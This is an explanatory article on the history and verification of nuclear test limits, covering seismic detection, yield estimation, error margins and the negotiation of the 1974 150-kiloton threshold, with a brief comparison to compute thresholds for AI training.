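# Nuclear test limits and what could be monitored, from the 1974 Threshold Test Ban to the zero-yield treaty, with lessons for AI training thresholds

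## Nuclear tests, yield and the first limits on testing

Nuclear test limits are rules, mostly treaties, that restrict the explosions states set off to develop and check their nuclear weapons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved American, Soviet and British testing underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, but it has not entered into force. Negotiators of all three treaties had to ask whether states could tell, often from thousands of kilometres away, that others were complying.

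| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 1974 | Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev sign the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
| 1976 | Gerald Ford and Brezhnev sign the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which extends the 150-kiloton limit to explosions for engineering work |
| 1988 | American and Soviet teams measure tests at each other's sites in the Joint Verification Experiment |
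| 1990 | The treaties of 1974 and 1976 enter into force, with new verification protocols |
| 1992 | The US Congress imposes a nine-month halt on American testing |
| 1996 | The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opens for signature |

### Why states test, and what yield measures

The United States tested mainly to develop new weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008). It also tested to make warheads safer, study the physics of the explosion, approve modified designs and maintain confidence in the stockpile. A test series also kept designers in practice, and rivals took note of it.

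The Soviet test series of 1961 gives some idea of how testing can improve weapons. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied the series. The panel concluded that Soviet designers had substantially increased the explosive force they could get from a bomb of a given weight and had shrunk the fission trigger, the smaller bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb.

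Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is 1,000 tons of TNT and a megaton is a million tons. Yields are usually compared with that of the Hiroshima bomb, about 15 kilotons. The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons is ten times that. The American "Bravo" test of 1954 released 15 megatons, 1,000 times the Hiroshima yield. The largest Soviet test, in October 1961, released 57 or 58 megatons by American estimates, nearly 4,000 times the Hiroshima yield. Other tests were far below the 1974 limit, such as the American "Rainier" test of 1957, which released 1.7 kilotons.

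The state that sets off a bomb can measure its yield on the spot, but foreign observers of an underground test have to estimate the yield in kilotons from the shaking of the ground alone.

### Fallout and the move underground

Until the late 1950s the nuclear powers conducted nearly all their tests in the open air. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from the Bravo test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that atmospheric testing harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised concerns about strontium-90 in food. In 2001, two American health agencies tentatively estimated that fallout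 from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Testers themselves wanted to go underground to avoid long waits for suitable winds. Gerald Johnson, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory's test programme, recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would carry the debris somewhere acceptable. On 19 September 1957 his colleagues fired Rainier beneath the Nevada desert, the first nuclear explosion whose radioactive products stayed entirely below ground.

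That technique made the 1963 treaty possible. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crosses the border of the state that conducts them. It has no inspection provisions, because each side could monitor the three banned environments with its own aircraft, satellites and sensors. President Kennedy said in a television address on 26 July 1963 that the treaty "prohibits only those tests that we ourselves can police," according to a transcript published by Buyout Footage, a stock-film company.

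The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did very little to slow weapons development. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on a vigorous underground testing programme, and Kennedy agreed. Six states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, or about one a week. Much of the public pressure for a full ban disappeared with the fallout, and the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a chapter of a 1985 history of arms control, finds little serious effort toward one for the next 14 years.

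### The inspection deadlock

Dwight Eisenhower, Kennedy, Nikita Khrushchev and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan had all wanted, or at least proposed, more than this. They could not agree on a ban on underground tests, which could be hard to distinguish from earthquakes.

In 1958, scientists knew one way to tell an earthquake from an explosion at a distance. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the first jolt at every seismic station should be upward. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, and at least some stations record a first jolt downward. But when the event is weak, background noise hides the direction of the first jolt. American officials concluded that a foreign team would sometimes have to inspect the site.

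In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva at what became known as the Conference of Experts and agreed on a design for a monitoring network of 160 to 170 manned land stations and ten ships. The network would identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. The remaining 10 percent would require on-site inspections, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

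Within months, American negotiators took much of this back. In January 1959 they said that data from new tests in Nevada put the 90 percent mark nearer 20 kilotons than 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be mistaken for 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Then Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, calculated that setting off a bomb in a big enough underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to cheat on it.

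Romney's figure was badly wrong. Richards and Zavales put the true number of such earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China at "approximately zero" a year, which seismologists could see by the early 1970s. Richards has since argued publicly for the 1996 treaty, so he is not neutral, but three decades of recorded explosions support the correction, and Burr and Montford also call the American revision erroneous. The cavity idea held up better. Small chemical explosions in cavities supported it in 1960, though the effect was weaker than Latter's factor of 300.

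With the technical floor in dispute, both governments bargained over a yearly quota of inspections. The United States asked for 20 a year in 1960 and for 12 to 20 in 1961. The Soviet Union offered three, then withdrew the offer in November 1961 because, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, it said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies." After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the two sides came closer, partly because of a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections. Kennedy replied on 28 December, in a letter the White House released the next month, that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten (Kennedy 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). Khrushchev answered that "inspection is not necessary" in general, and that he had offered two or three a year only for the sake of an agreement.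 Kennedy lowered his request to seven.

Some participants thought five inspections a year was the obvious compromise. According to the National Academies, neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced the military, the weapons laboratories and a sceptical Congress, and Khrushchev told Western visitors that offering three had already used up his credit with his colleagues. Agreement on five would still have left disputes over how many automatic seismic stations to place on Soviet soil (three against eight to ten) and what inspectors could do once they arrived.

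The two numbers also came from different kinds of reasoning, as Kennedy and Macmillan acknowledged in a joint message to Khrushchev (*Telegram From the Department of State*). The Americans wanted to inspect a sample, perhaps a fifth of the unidentified events, so that a cheat would have to reckon with being caught. Moscow saw any quota as a political concession, and a dangerous one. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections and accepted a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

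The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a White House fact sheet with the treaty texts attached, reports that the United States spent over $300 million in a decade on research into the problem. After that research, the United States still held that a complete ban needed some on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union still held that it needed none. In the spring of 1974 the two governments again set the full ban aside and looked for another partial limit.

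### By size, by number, by place, or altogether

A treaty can limit where tests take place, how many there are, or how large each explosion is, or it can ban explosions altogether. The 1963 treaty limited testing by place. In 1974 the two powers promised to keep the number of their tests "to a minimum," a phrase nobody could enforce. Congress set a more exact limit in 1992, allowing only five tests a year after the halt, mostly for safety and reliability, according to *White Paper on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Bunn, Drell and colleagues, 2000).

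These rules require different kinds of monitoring. To check a limit on the number of tests, monitors must detect each test and recognise it as nuclear. For a limit on place, they must also locate it. A limit on size requires them to work out the yield, which is harder. Under a total ban they no longer need the yield, since any nuclear explosion is a violation, but they must detect even the smallest explosions.

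Drafters can combine these types, and the 1974 treaty has elements of the first three. It caps the size of weapon tests, vaguely commits both countries to limiting their number, and confines them to named sites. Naming the sites also removed the need to judge whether an explosion had a military or peaceful purpose. Both countries had used nuclear explosives for civil engineering, or hoped to, and a peaceful device is physically much the same as a weapon. The treaty's protocol therefore counts every explosion at a named site as a weapon test and every explosion elsewhere as peaceful.

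A limit on size also needs a unit, and the choice can matter a great deal. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of a seismic signal, and the drafters preferred it to yield because the same bomb shakes some kinds of rock harder than others. The formula American experts used at the time was

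magnitude = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

which puts 4.75 at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons in the Nevada rock where the Americans tested, and at only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The same number would have held Soviet testers to about a quarter of the yield open to their American rivals, and in 1960 neither side knew it.

Some limits are caps, above which an activity is forbidden, and others are triggers, above which it may go ahead only with duties attached, such as notice, inspection or a licence. The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions uses both. It caps any single explosion at 150 kilotons. A group of explosions fired within seconds of one another may total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeds 150, foreign observers have the right to attend and lower instruments into the holes. The negotiators needed that trigger because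 distant seismometers register only the group's total. Setting a trigger too low wastes some inspectors' time, whereas setting a cap too low stops work that a government may care about enough to refuse the treaty.

### Where to draw the line

Anyone who writes a limit on testing has to choose whether to set it at a level monitors can detect, to set it at the level where the danger begins, or to use a rule simple enough to need no number.

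In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1960) proposed ending all underground tests "which can be monitored." When a reporter asked for a figure in kilotons, he said that it would have to go back to the technical people. Limiting a ban to what can be monitored keeps a government from signing an agreement it cannot check, but tests too small to detect may still be dangerous. In 1962 a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze estimated that the proposed network could detect explosions down to between 1.5 and 20 kilotons, depending on the rock. Nitze said the Soviet Union could still study most of the important technical principles of weapons development with tests below that limit.

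The 1963 treaty's clause on debris is based on the harm itself, which is fallout that crosses a border. The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 came mainly from weapons needs and summit bargaining. A ban on all explosions needs no number until someone asks what counts as an explosion, a question that led in the 1990s to the idea of zero yield. In the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 study of seismic monitoring, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment points out that every network has a level below which it cannot monitor with high confidence, whatever the treaty forbids. The office treats whether a treaty is still worth having with that gap as a political judgment about risks and benefits.

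Drafters of treaties on artificial intelligence face the same choice. They have to say which training runs a treaty covers, and many proposals do so by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like yield, training compute is a single number that is only a proxy for danger, and outsiders may find it hard to measure. A treaty could use it as a cap or as a trigger.

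## Detecting, identifying and measuring an underground explosion

Monitoring a limit on underground tests from abroad involves up to three tasks: noticing an event (detection), distinguishing a nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a mine blast (identification), and estimating the explosion's size (yield estimation). Monitors can detect somewhat smaller explosions than they can identify. Yield estimates are uncertain at every size, with an error roughly proportional to the yield, and this matters most near a legal limit. In 1974 American seismologists could detect Soviet tests far smaller than 150 kilotons, but they could not have told from afar whether a test was 140 kilotons or 170.

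### How the ground carries the signal

A nuclear explosion releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. It vaporises the nearest rock and drives out a shock wave, which crushes rock for some distance, then weakens until it can only compress the rock. Beyond that point the shock wave continues as seismic waves, which carry only a few percent of the explosion's energy.

P waves compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. They pass deep through the Earth and arrive first. Rayleigh waves roll along the surface. Both can cross thousands of kilometres, which mattered because American scientists had no stations near the Soviet test site until 1986.

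Seismologists turn each kind of wave into a magnitude. For P waves, the Office of Technology Assessment gives the formula as

P-wave magnitude = log₁₀(A/T) + B,

where A is the largest ground motion in the first few seconds, in millionths of a millimetre, T is the duration of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and B corrects for distance. An increase of one unit means ground motion ten times as large. Surface waves have a similar formula and give a separate magnitude, so one event has several magnitudes, and they can differ widely.

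### Detection

Modern seismometers can register extremely small movements, so background noise usually limits what they can detect. Wind, ocean waves and traffic keep the ground trembling, which hides weak signals. Analysts can detect weaker signals by adding together the records from a group of seismometers, called an array, because the signal adds up while the noise partly cancels. On 11 July 1985 an array in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of about a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise.

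A single station's record is seldom enough to locate or identify an event. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore based its 1988 estimates on a 90 percent chance that at least four stations would detect the signal. It expected that by 1991, stations with publicly available data would detect events down to magnitude 4.2 anywhere on Earth, equivalent to a test of one or two kilotons. Its thresholds for the Soviet Union were lower. The table lists these thresholds with the number of earthquakes that monitors would have to distinguish from tests.

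| Magnitude | Stations able to detect it in the Soviet Union | Equivalent nuclear test | Earthquakes a year on Soviet land at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Open stations outside the country, as of 1988 | about 1 kiloton | 183 |
| 3.5 | A proposed network of a dozen or so arrays, all outside the country | under 1 kiloton | 500 |
| 2.5 | A proposed network of 30 arrays inside the country, added to those outside | 0.01 to 0.1 kiloton | 4,000 |

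Monitors in 1974 had older instruments, but they could already detect tests far below 150 kilotons. In 1960 the United States had proposed a limit equivalent to about 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) plots magnitudes for Soviet tests back to 1964. A 150-kiloton test at the main Soviet site has a P-wave magnitude of about 6.1 or 6.2. Its signal is more than 100 times as strong as one of magnitude 4.0, so monitors had no reason to fear missing such a test.

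### Identification

Earthquakes become about eight times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. About two-thirds of Soviet earthquakes happen at sea, mostly off the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, where underwater microphones can identify an explosion in the water. The rest have to be distinguished from explosions in other ways.

Seismologists rely heavily on location and depth to distinguish earthquakes from explosions. Drillers have almost never gone deeper than 10 kilometres, and the deepest nuclear explosions took place at about 2.5 kilometres. Seismologists cannot measure the depth of a distant event exactly, so the Office of Technology Assessment suggested treating an event as certainly an earthquake only if they were highly confident that it began below 15 kilometres. Location and depth together rule out an explosion for more than 90 percent of Soviet events.

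For the events that remain, seismologists compare P waves with surface waves. An explosion pushes outward from a small source, so most of its energy goes into P waves. An earthquake's slip spreads over a much larger area and produces mostly sideways motion and longer waves. An earthquake therefore tends to have a larger surface-wave magnitude than an explosion with the same P-wave magnitude. The comparison is less reliable for small events because their surface waves become too weak to distinguish from the noise.

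Seismologists learned not to trust such tests until they had tried them on real recordings. Some had claimed that because an explosion pushes equally in all directions, it would produce almost no Love waves, which shake the surface from side to side. But by the early 1960s stations had recorded strong Love waves from several explosions. Evernden and Marsh explain that an explosion shatters a ball of rock, and if the surrounding rock is already under strain, it shifts somewhat as it would in an earthquake, producing these waves.

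Below about a kiloton, mining also complicates monitoring, because a chemical blast produces much the same waves as a nuclear one. About 20 American mines each fired blasts of around 0.2 kilotons tens of times a year. Miners usually set off a hundred or more small charges in quick succession, which spreads the source out and can leave a recognisable pattern, but a large single salvo could still mask a small nuclear test. A tester could also reduce a larger bomb's signal to this range by muffling the explosion in a cavity.

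Identifying an explosion takes a clearer signal than detecting one, so the identification threshold is always higher. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment put it at about 1 kiloton for a good network outside the Soviet Union, if the tester did not try to hide the explosion. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) reported that experts generally agreed that 25 to 30 stations inside each country could identify muffled explosions down to a few kilotons. They favoured tighter limits on testing, but they relied partly on an analysis from Livermore, one of the laboratories that designed the weapons.

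Distinguishing explosions near 150 kilotons from earthquakes posed little difficulty, because only about 23 earthquakes a year on Soviet land reach magnitude 5.0 and the treaty confined weapon tests to named sites.

### From magnitude to yield

To get from the strength of a signal to the yield, seismologists use a relation of the same form as the American formula of 1960:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

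Seismologists find a and b by fitting a line through explosions whose yields they know. Until the late 1980s, nearly all of these were American, with a few French tests in the Sahara, because the Soviet Union had announced the yields of only a few of its tests.

The American government kept its constants secret. Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, published a version for the larger tests in Nevada:

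log₁₀(yield) = 1.25 × P-wave magnitude − 4.95.

Solving this for magnitude gives a = 3.96 and b = 0.80. Evernden and Marsh found that a test of the same yield at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, has a P-wave magnitude 0.45 higher. This difference, the test-site bias, raises a to 4.41. Evernden and Marsh also give a relation for surface waves, log₁₀(yield) = 0.762 × surface-wave magnitude − 1, which holds for explosions in hard rock anywhere.

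| Relation | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P waves, Nevada | 3.96 | 0.80 | 5.70 |
| P waves, Semipalatinsk | 4.41 | 0.80 | 6.15 |
| Surface waves, hard rock anywhere | 1.31 | 1.31 | 4.17 |

With b at 0.80, doubling the yield raises the P-wave magnitude by only 0.24, so a small error in magnitude leads to a large error in estimated yield.

The constants depend on the ground around the bomb. Dry, porous rock absorbs energy as its pores collapse, so a bomb there shakes the Earth less than the same bomb in solid or water-soaked rock. The negotiators of 1974 knew this, and the treaty's protocol, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, required each side to give the other the density and water content of the rock at its test sites and the depth of the water table.

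Depth matters partly because a deeper hole is more likely to reach wet rock. Testers also bury larger bombs deeper to contain the explosion. Evernden and Marsh estimated the yields of unannounced American tests from their published depths by assuming a depth of about 450 feet times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, which gives about 2,400 feet (730 metres) for 150 kilotons. Small bombs go into shallow holes, where the rock may be dry, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that yield estimates below 10 kilotons may always be less certain. It suggested requiring testers to fire small bombs below the water table.

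### A Soviet test measured with Nevada's constants

Most of the difference between Nevada and Semipalatinsk arises far below the test sites. The western United States is geologically young, and the hot upper mantle beneath Nevada absorbs P waves strongly. Kazakhstan is old and stable, and the cold rock beneath it absorbs them much less. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot zone.

Suppose the Soviet Union fires exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so stations abroad should record a P-wave magnitude of 4.41 + 0.80 × 2.176, or 6.15. An analyst who applies the Nevada relation to that reading gets

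log₁₀(yield) = 1.25 × 6.15 − 4.95 = 2.74,

which is a yield of about 550 kilotons. The estimate is 3.7 times too high. Because magnitude is logarithmic, the bias multiplies every yield by the same factor, and a lawful 40-kiloton test would look like 146.

To measure the error, Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet tests twice, once from P waves with Nevada's constants and once from surface waves. The P-wave yields were three to four times as large. They independently found the same bias, 0.45, from the travel times of P waves from distant earthquakes. Another method, based on how much high-frequency motion the waves lose on the way, had reportedly given 0.35, with a possible error of 0.1. The Office of Technology Assessment put the offset at 0.3 to 0.4. Evernden and Marsh were arguing that the Soviet Union had kept to the treaty, and their estimate is the one that most favours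 that case. Even with a bias of 0.35, the Nevada relation would overestimate a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 410 kilotons.

According to Evernden and Marsh, the American government did not correct for this bias until 1977, when it adopted a correction of 0.2 magnitude units. If the true bias was 0.45, the government would still have estimated a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 310 kilotons, which helps explain the later charges that the Soviet Union was breaking the limit.

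### Random error and systematic error

Stations record different magnitudes for the same explosion because rock structures bend and scatter the waves, and the ground under some stations amplifies them. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the typical spread (one standard deviation) at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Correcting for each station's known bias reduces it to between 0.1 and 0.15. *Maximum-Likelihood Network Magnitude Estimates of Low-Yield Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a statistical analysis of 35,211 station readings from six test sites, reduced the scatter for Soviet explosions by a factor of 1.2 to 3 by correcting for the waves' path as well as the station.

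Averaging across stations removes much of the remaining error. If the errors are independent, averaging n stations divides the error by the square root of n. With a spread of 0.35 magnitude units per station, 25 stations reduce the error to 0.07, or about 22 percent in yield, and 100 stations reduce it to 0.035.

A bias is the same at every station, so averaging their readings doesn't reduce it. If analysts used Nevada's constants for the Soviet test above, adding stations would make them more confident in the wrong estimate of 550 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this to taking the temperature with thermometers that all have the wrong zero.

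Some errors fall between these cases. Geological structures near the shot can focus the waves towards one continent, so that every station there reads high. Adding stations in other directions helps, but adding more on the same continent does not. An error may also look random until someone finds its cause and corrects for it.

Nobody could separate a 140-kiloton test from a 170-kiloton one. At 0.80 magnitude units per tenfold increase in yield, their magnitudes differ by less than 0.07. A large, well-placed network might have averaged its random error down to that level, but the proposed values of the bias ranged from 0.2 to 0.45, a spread almost four times as large as the difference between the two tests.

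Edward Ifft, deputy to the chief American negotiator in Moscow in 1974, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that scientists knew at the time that seismic yield estimates were highly uncertain. The same data could support a yield above or below 150 kilotons. Even the testers could not predict their own yields exactly.

### Ways to narrow the error

One remedy is to combine estimates from different kinds of waves. On tests in Nevada, P waves alone gave the yield to within a factor of 1.45 in 95 percent of cases. The factor was 1.74 for Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, and 2.13 for seismic moment, a measure of the explosion's force derived from surface waves. The errors of the three methods were independent. The Pentagon's research agency averaged the estimates, giving the more accurate ones more weight, and got a factor of 1.33. The Office of Technology Assessment reports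 that most seismologists expected the same technique to give a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 at Semipalatinsk. The expected factor was larger there because the bias was uncertain.

Calibration corrects the bias directly. One side sets off an explosion whose yield the other side knows or can measure on the spot, and distant stations record its magnitude for comparison with later tests. The comparison is valid only where the geology is uniform, so a large or varied site needs several such explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibration to reduce the uncertainty of seismic yield estimates at Semipalatinsk to a factor of 1.3, and Soviet seismologists told their American colleagues that they had achieved 1.2 at their own site.

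The 1974 protocol provided for an exchange of calibration data only once the treaty was in force, so seismologists had to work without it for 16 years. In *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, Ringdal and Marshall (1989) credit the treaty with focusing attention on the problem and describe considerable research and much progress after 1974. Direct data on some older tests became available later. According to *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site* (1992), the Pentagon's research agency had by then obtained Soviet yields for more than 40 explosions at Novaya Zemlya.

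The main alternative to seismology was the hydrodynamic method, which measures the shock wave from inside the test site. In the American version, CORRTEX, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable as it spreads, and equipment at the surface tracks how fast the intact length shrinks. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the cable shortens more quickly. For a 150-kiloton test, the useful readings come between about 0.5 and 2.6 thousandths of a second after detonation, when the shock front is 11 to 24 metres out.

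Official statements put CORRTEX's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons at Soviet sites, though some scientists thought it was somewhat larger. An error of one metre in the distance between cable and bomb shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The standard formula can also be wrong in some types of rock. For one small test in loose, dry sediment, it gave about 60 percent of the true yield. CORRTEX needs the tester's consent, advance notice and foreign technicians at the hole, so it cannot reveal a hidden test.

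### The margin a cap needs

Every yield estimate has some error, so a monitor has to decide how far above the limit, L, an estimate must be before it counts as evidence of cheating. Suppose a method's estimate falls within a factor R of the true yield 95 percent of the time, and the misses split evenly. The estimate is then more than R times the true yield in 2.5 percent of cases and less than 1/R of it in another 2.5 percent.

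If a country tests exactly at the cap, its estimated yield will exceed L × R once in 40 tests. A monitor who raises the alarm only above L × R will therefore rarely accuse a country that has complied.

A cheat who fires a larger yield Y will produce an estimate of at least Y ÷ R in 97.5 percent of cases. For that estimate to set off the alarm, Y ÷ R must be at least L × R. So the monitor reliably catches the cheat only when

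Y ≥ L × R².

With a cap of 150 kilotons and R = 2, the alarm threshold, L × R, is 300 kilotons, and reliable detection of cheating begins at 600. With R = 1.3, the figures are 195 and about 254. A test exactly at the threshold triggers the alarm half the time, and the chance rises gradually between there and the higher level.

Here is the rule applied to the uncertainties that the Office of Technology Assessment reports:

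| Method | R | Alarm (kilotons) | Cheating reliably caught from (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, standard accepted in 1974 | 2.5 | 375 | 938 |
| Seismic, official figure in 1987 | 2 | 300 | 600 |
| Seismic, several wave types, no calibration | 1.5 to 1.6 | 225 to 240 | 338 to 384 |
| Seismic, several wave types, calibrated site | 1.3 | 195 | 254 |
| Hydrodynamic (CORRTEX), above 50 kilotons | 1.3 | 195 | 254 |
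| Radiochemical analysis of debris | 1.1 | 165 | 182 |

In 1974, American officials described the uncertainty in yield estimates as a factor of two at 90 percent confidence, which is about 2.5 at the 95 percent level that later became customary. Calibrated seismology is as accurate as CORRTEX and does not require foreign personnel at every test. Radiochemical analysis is the most accurate of these methods, but it requires access to the site and may expose secrets about the weapon's design.

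A monitor could set a lower alarm threshold and accept more false alarms. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to enforcing a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but give a ticket above 65. By that standard, it judged that an estimate of 180 to 190 kilotons would show that a violation had likely taken place. The risk of wrongly accusing a country that complied depends on the uncertainty factor R. With R = 1.3, about one in 17 tests at the 150-kiloton cap would produce an estimate above 185 kilotons. With R = 2, more than one in four would. The risk also grows with repeated tests. With R = 2, 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more.

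A cheating country's risk of being caught also grows with each test. In 1987 the Defense Department official Robert Barker told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading. With R = 2, the chance that a 300-kiloton test is estimated at 150 or less is under one in 40, and the chance that this happens with two such tests is about one in 1,600. A cheat cannot treat the range between 150 and 600 kilotons as safe, because an estimate of a 300-kiloton test is as likely to be too high as too low.

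That reassurance holds only for random error, because the odds multiply only if the errors in different tests are independent. According to the same study, most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests near 150 kilotons was systematic, because nobody had calibrated the site. A systematic error recurs in every test and can go in either direction. If analysts subtract 0.1 magnitude units too much for the bias, they estimate every 200-kiloton test at 150, and a government that knows this can exploit it. If they subtract too little, they accuse a government that has kept to the limit. With the 1977 correction of 0.2 and a true bias of 0.45, a lawful test at the 150-kiloton cap would appear to be just above 300 kilotons, so even the generous alarm for R = 2 would go off slightly more than half the time.

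Drafters can also use the rule in reverse. If they decide that nobody should get away with a test above 150 kilotons, they have to set the legal cap at 150 ÷ R², which is about 89 kilotons with R = 1.3 and 37.5 kilotons with R = 2. The doubtful zone is proportional to the cap, so it matters less as the cap comes down. With R = 2, estimates for a test at a 100-kiloton limit would mostly fall between 50 and 200 kilotons, and those for a test at a 1-kiloton limit between 0.5 and 2 kilotons, and a government gains much less from an extra kiloton than from an extra hundred.

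## How the 150-kiloton limit was chosen

The United States and the Soviet Union set the legal limit at exactly 150 kilotons, with no margin for uncertainty in yield estimates. The choice of number owed more to the weapons programme and summit politics than to monitoring, which influenced how the negotiators wrote the rule. American papers from 1974 show that officials believed they could monitor a much lower limit, though summaries of the treaty often attribute the figure to what seismometers could detect. Many of these papers are now public in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*, the State Department's collection of declassified records.

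### The options of March 1974

In February 1974 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, indicated to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state and national security adviser, that Moscow would like to do something about nuclear testing at that summer's summit. Around the same time Kissinger ordered the agencies to study every kind of limit, including threshold bans "at various yield/magnitude levels". He wanted the results by 1 May, according to the Office of the Historian's text of *National Security Study Memorandum 195*.

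Kissinger was due in Moscow in March, before the study would be ready, so his staff wrote him a shorter analysis. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* described four possible agreements: a complete ban, a ban above a threshold, a yearly quota of tests, and a moratorium. A complete ban would revive the old quarrel over on-site inspection. Soviet officials had also said privately that every nuclear power would have to join, which China would not do, and Lodal suspected that embarrassing China was part of the appeal. He thought a moratorium might remove the urgency from further negotiation. A threshold ban had the fewest problems, but he called it "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance" and advised Kissinger not to raise the subject himself.

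Lodal's estimates of what the United States could monitor are hard to reconcile with the popular explanation of the 150-kiloton figure. He wrote that distant seismometers could detect and identify all but about 2 percent of events as strong as an ordinary 5-kiloton test, which left about four doubtful events a year. He also wrote that the United States could verify a ban on tests above magnitude 4.5 "with high confidence". That magnitude corresponded to 5 kilotons in hard rock and 50 in soft, so even the upper figure was a third of the eventual limit. Some senators were more confident. A 1973 statement in the Congressional Record put the threshold for reliable identification at "a few kilotons" and argued that on-site inspections added very little.

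On 20 March Kissinger agreed with his staff that a threshold ban made the most sense, and he asked how it would affect the warhead for the planned Trident missile. The reply came the next day. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, offered three illustrative caps, all written as seismic magnitudes. (Helmut Sonnenfeldt was counselor of the State Department.)

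| Cap | Yield it would allow, by their conversion |
|---|---|
| Magnitude 5.75 | about 140 kilotons in hard rock |
| Magnitude 4.5 | 5 kilotons in hard rock to 50 in soft |
| Magnitude 4.0 | 2 kilotons to 20 |

They expected the highest of these to be "an international laughing matter" unless the two powers also promised to lower it over time. But if Kissinger decided to raise the idea in Moscow, they advised him to name either no number or a very high one, such as 5.75, until the agencies had finished their study and reached some consensus. The 5.75 figure was close to the final limit, and they suggested it for the sake of agreement within the government.

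Both memos mention two criteria for a good threshold. It should match what the United States could verify with its own instruments, and it should allow the testing that the United States wanted to continue. Monitoring alone would have allowed a cap of 4.5, but American officials were looking at higher figures because they wanted to go on testing.

### Magnitude or yield

The March options did not include a simple cap on yield. The closest was a moratorium on tests above a "given seismic yield", which Lodal and Sonnenfeldt mentioned in two sentences. By June the Americans had changed their minds about a cap.

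A cap on seismic magnitude is convenient for monitors, because analysts can compare the magnitude they measure with the limit without arguing about what kind of rock surrounded the bomb. But testers cannot predict exactly how strong a signal an explosion will send abroad, so they may break the limit by accident, and a deliberate violator can claim to have done the same. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected the Soviets to test right up to the limit while American testers stayed cautiously below it. A magnitude cap also encourages decoupling, in which a bomb is muffled in a large cavity, because the bomb could exceed the intended yield and still be legal. Rules against cavities would have been hard to negotiate and to check.

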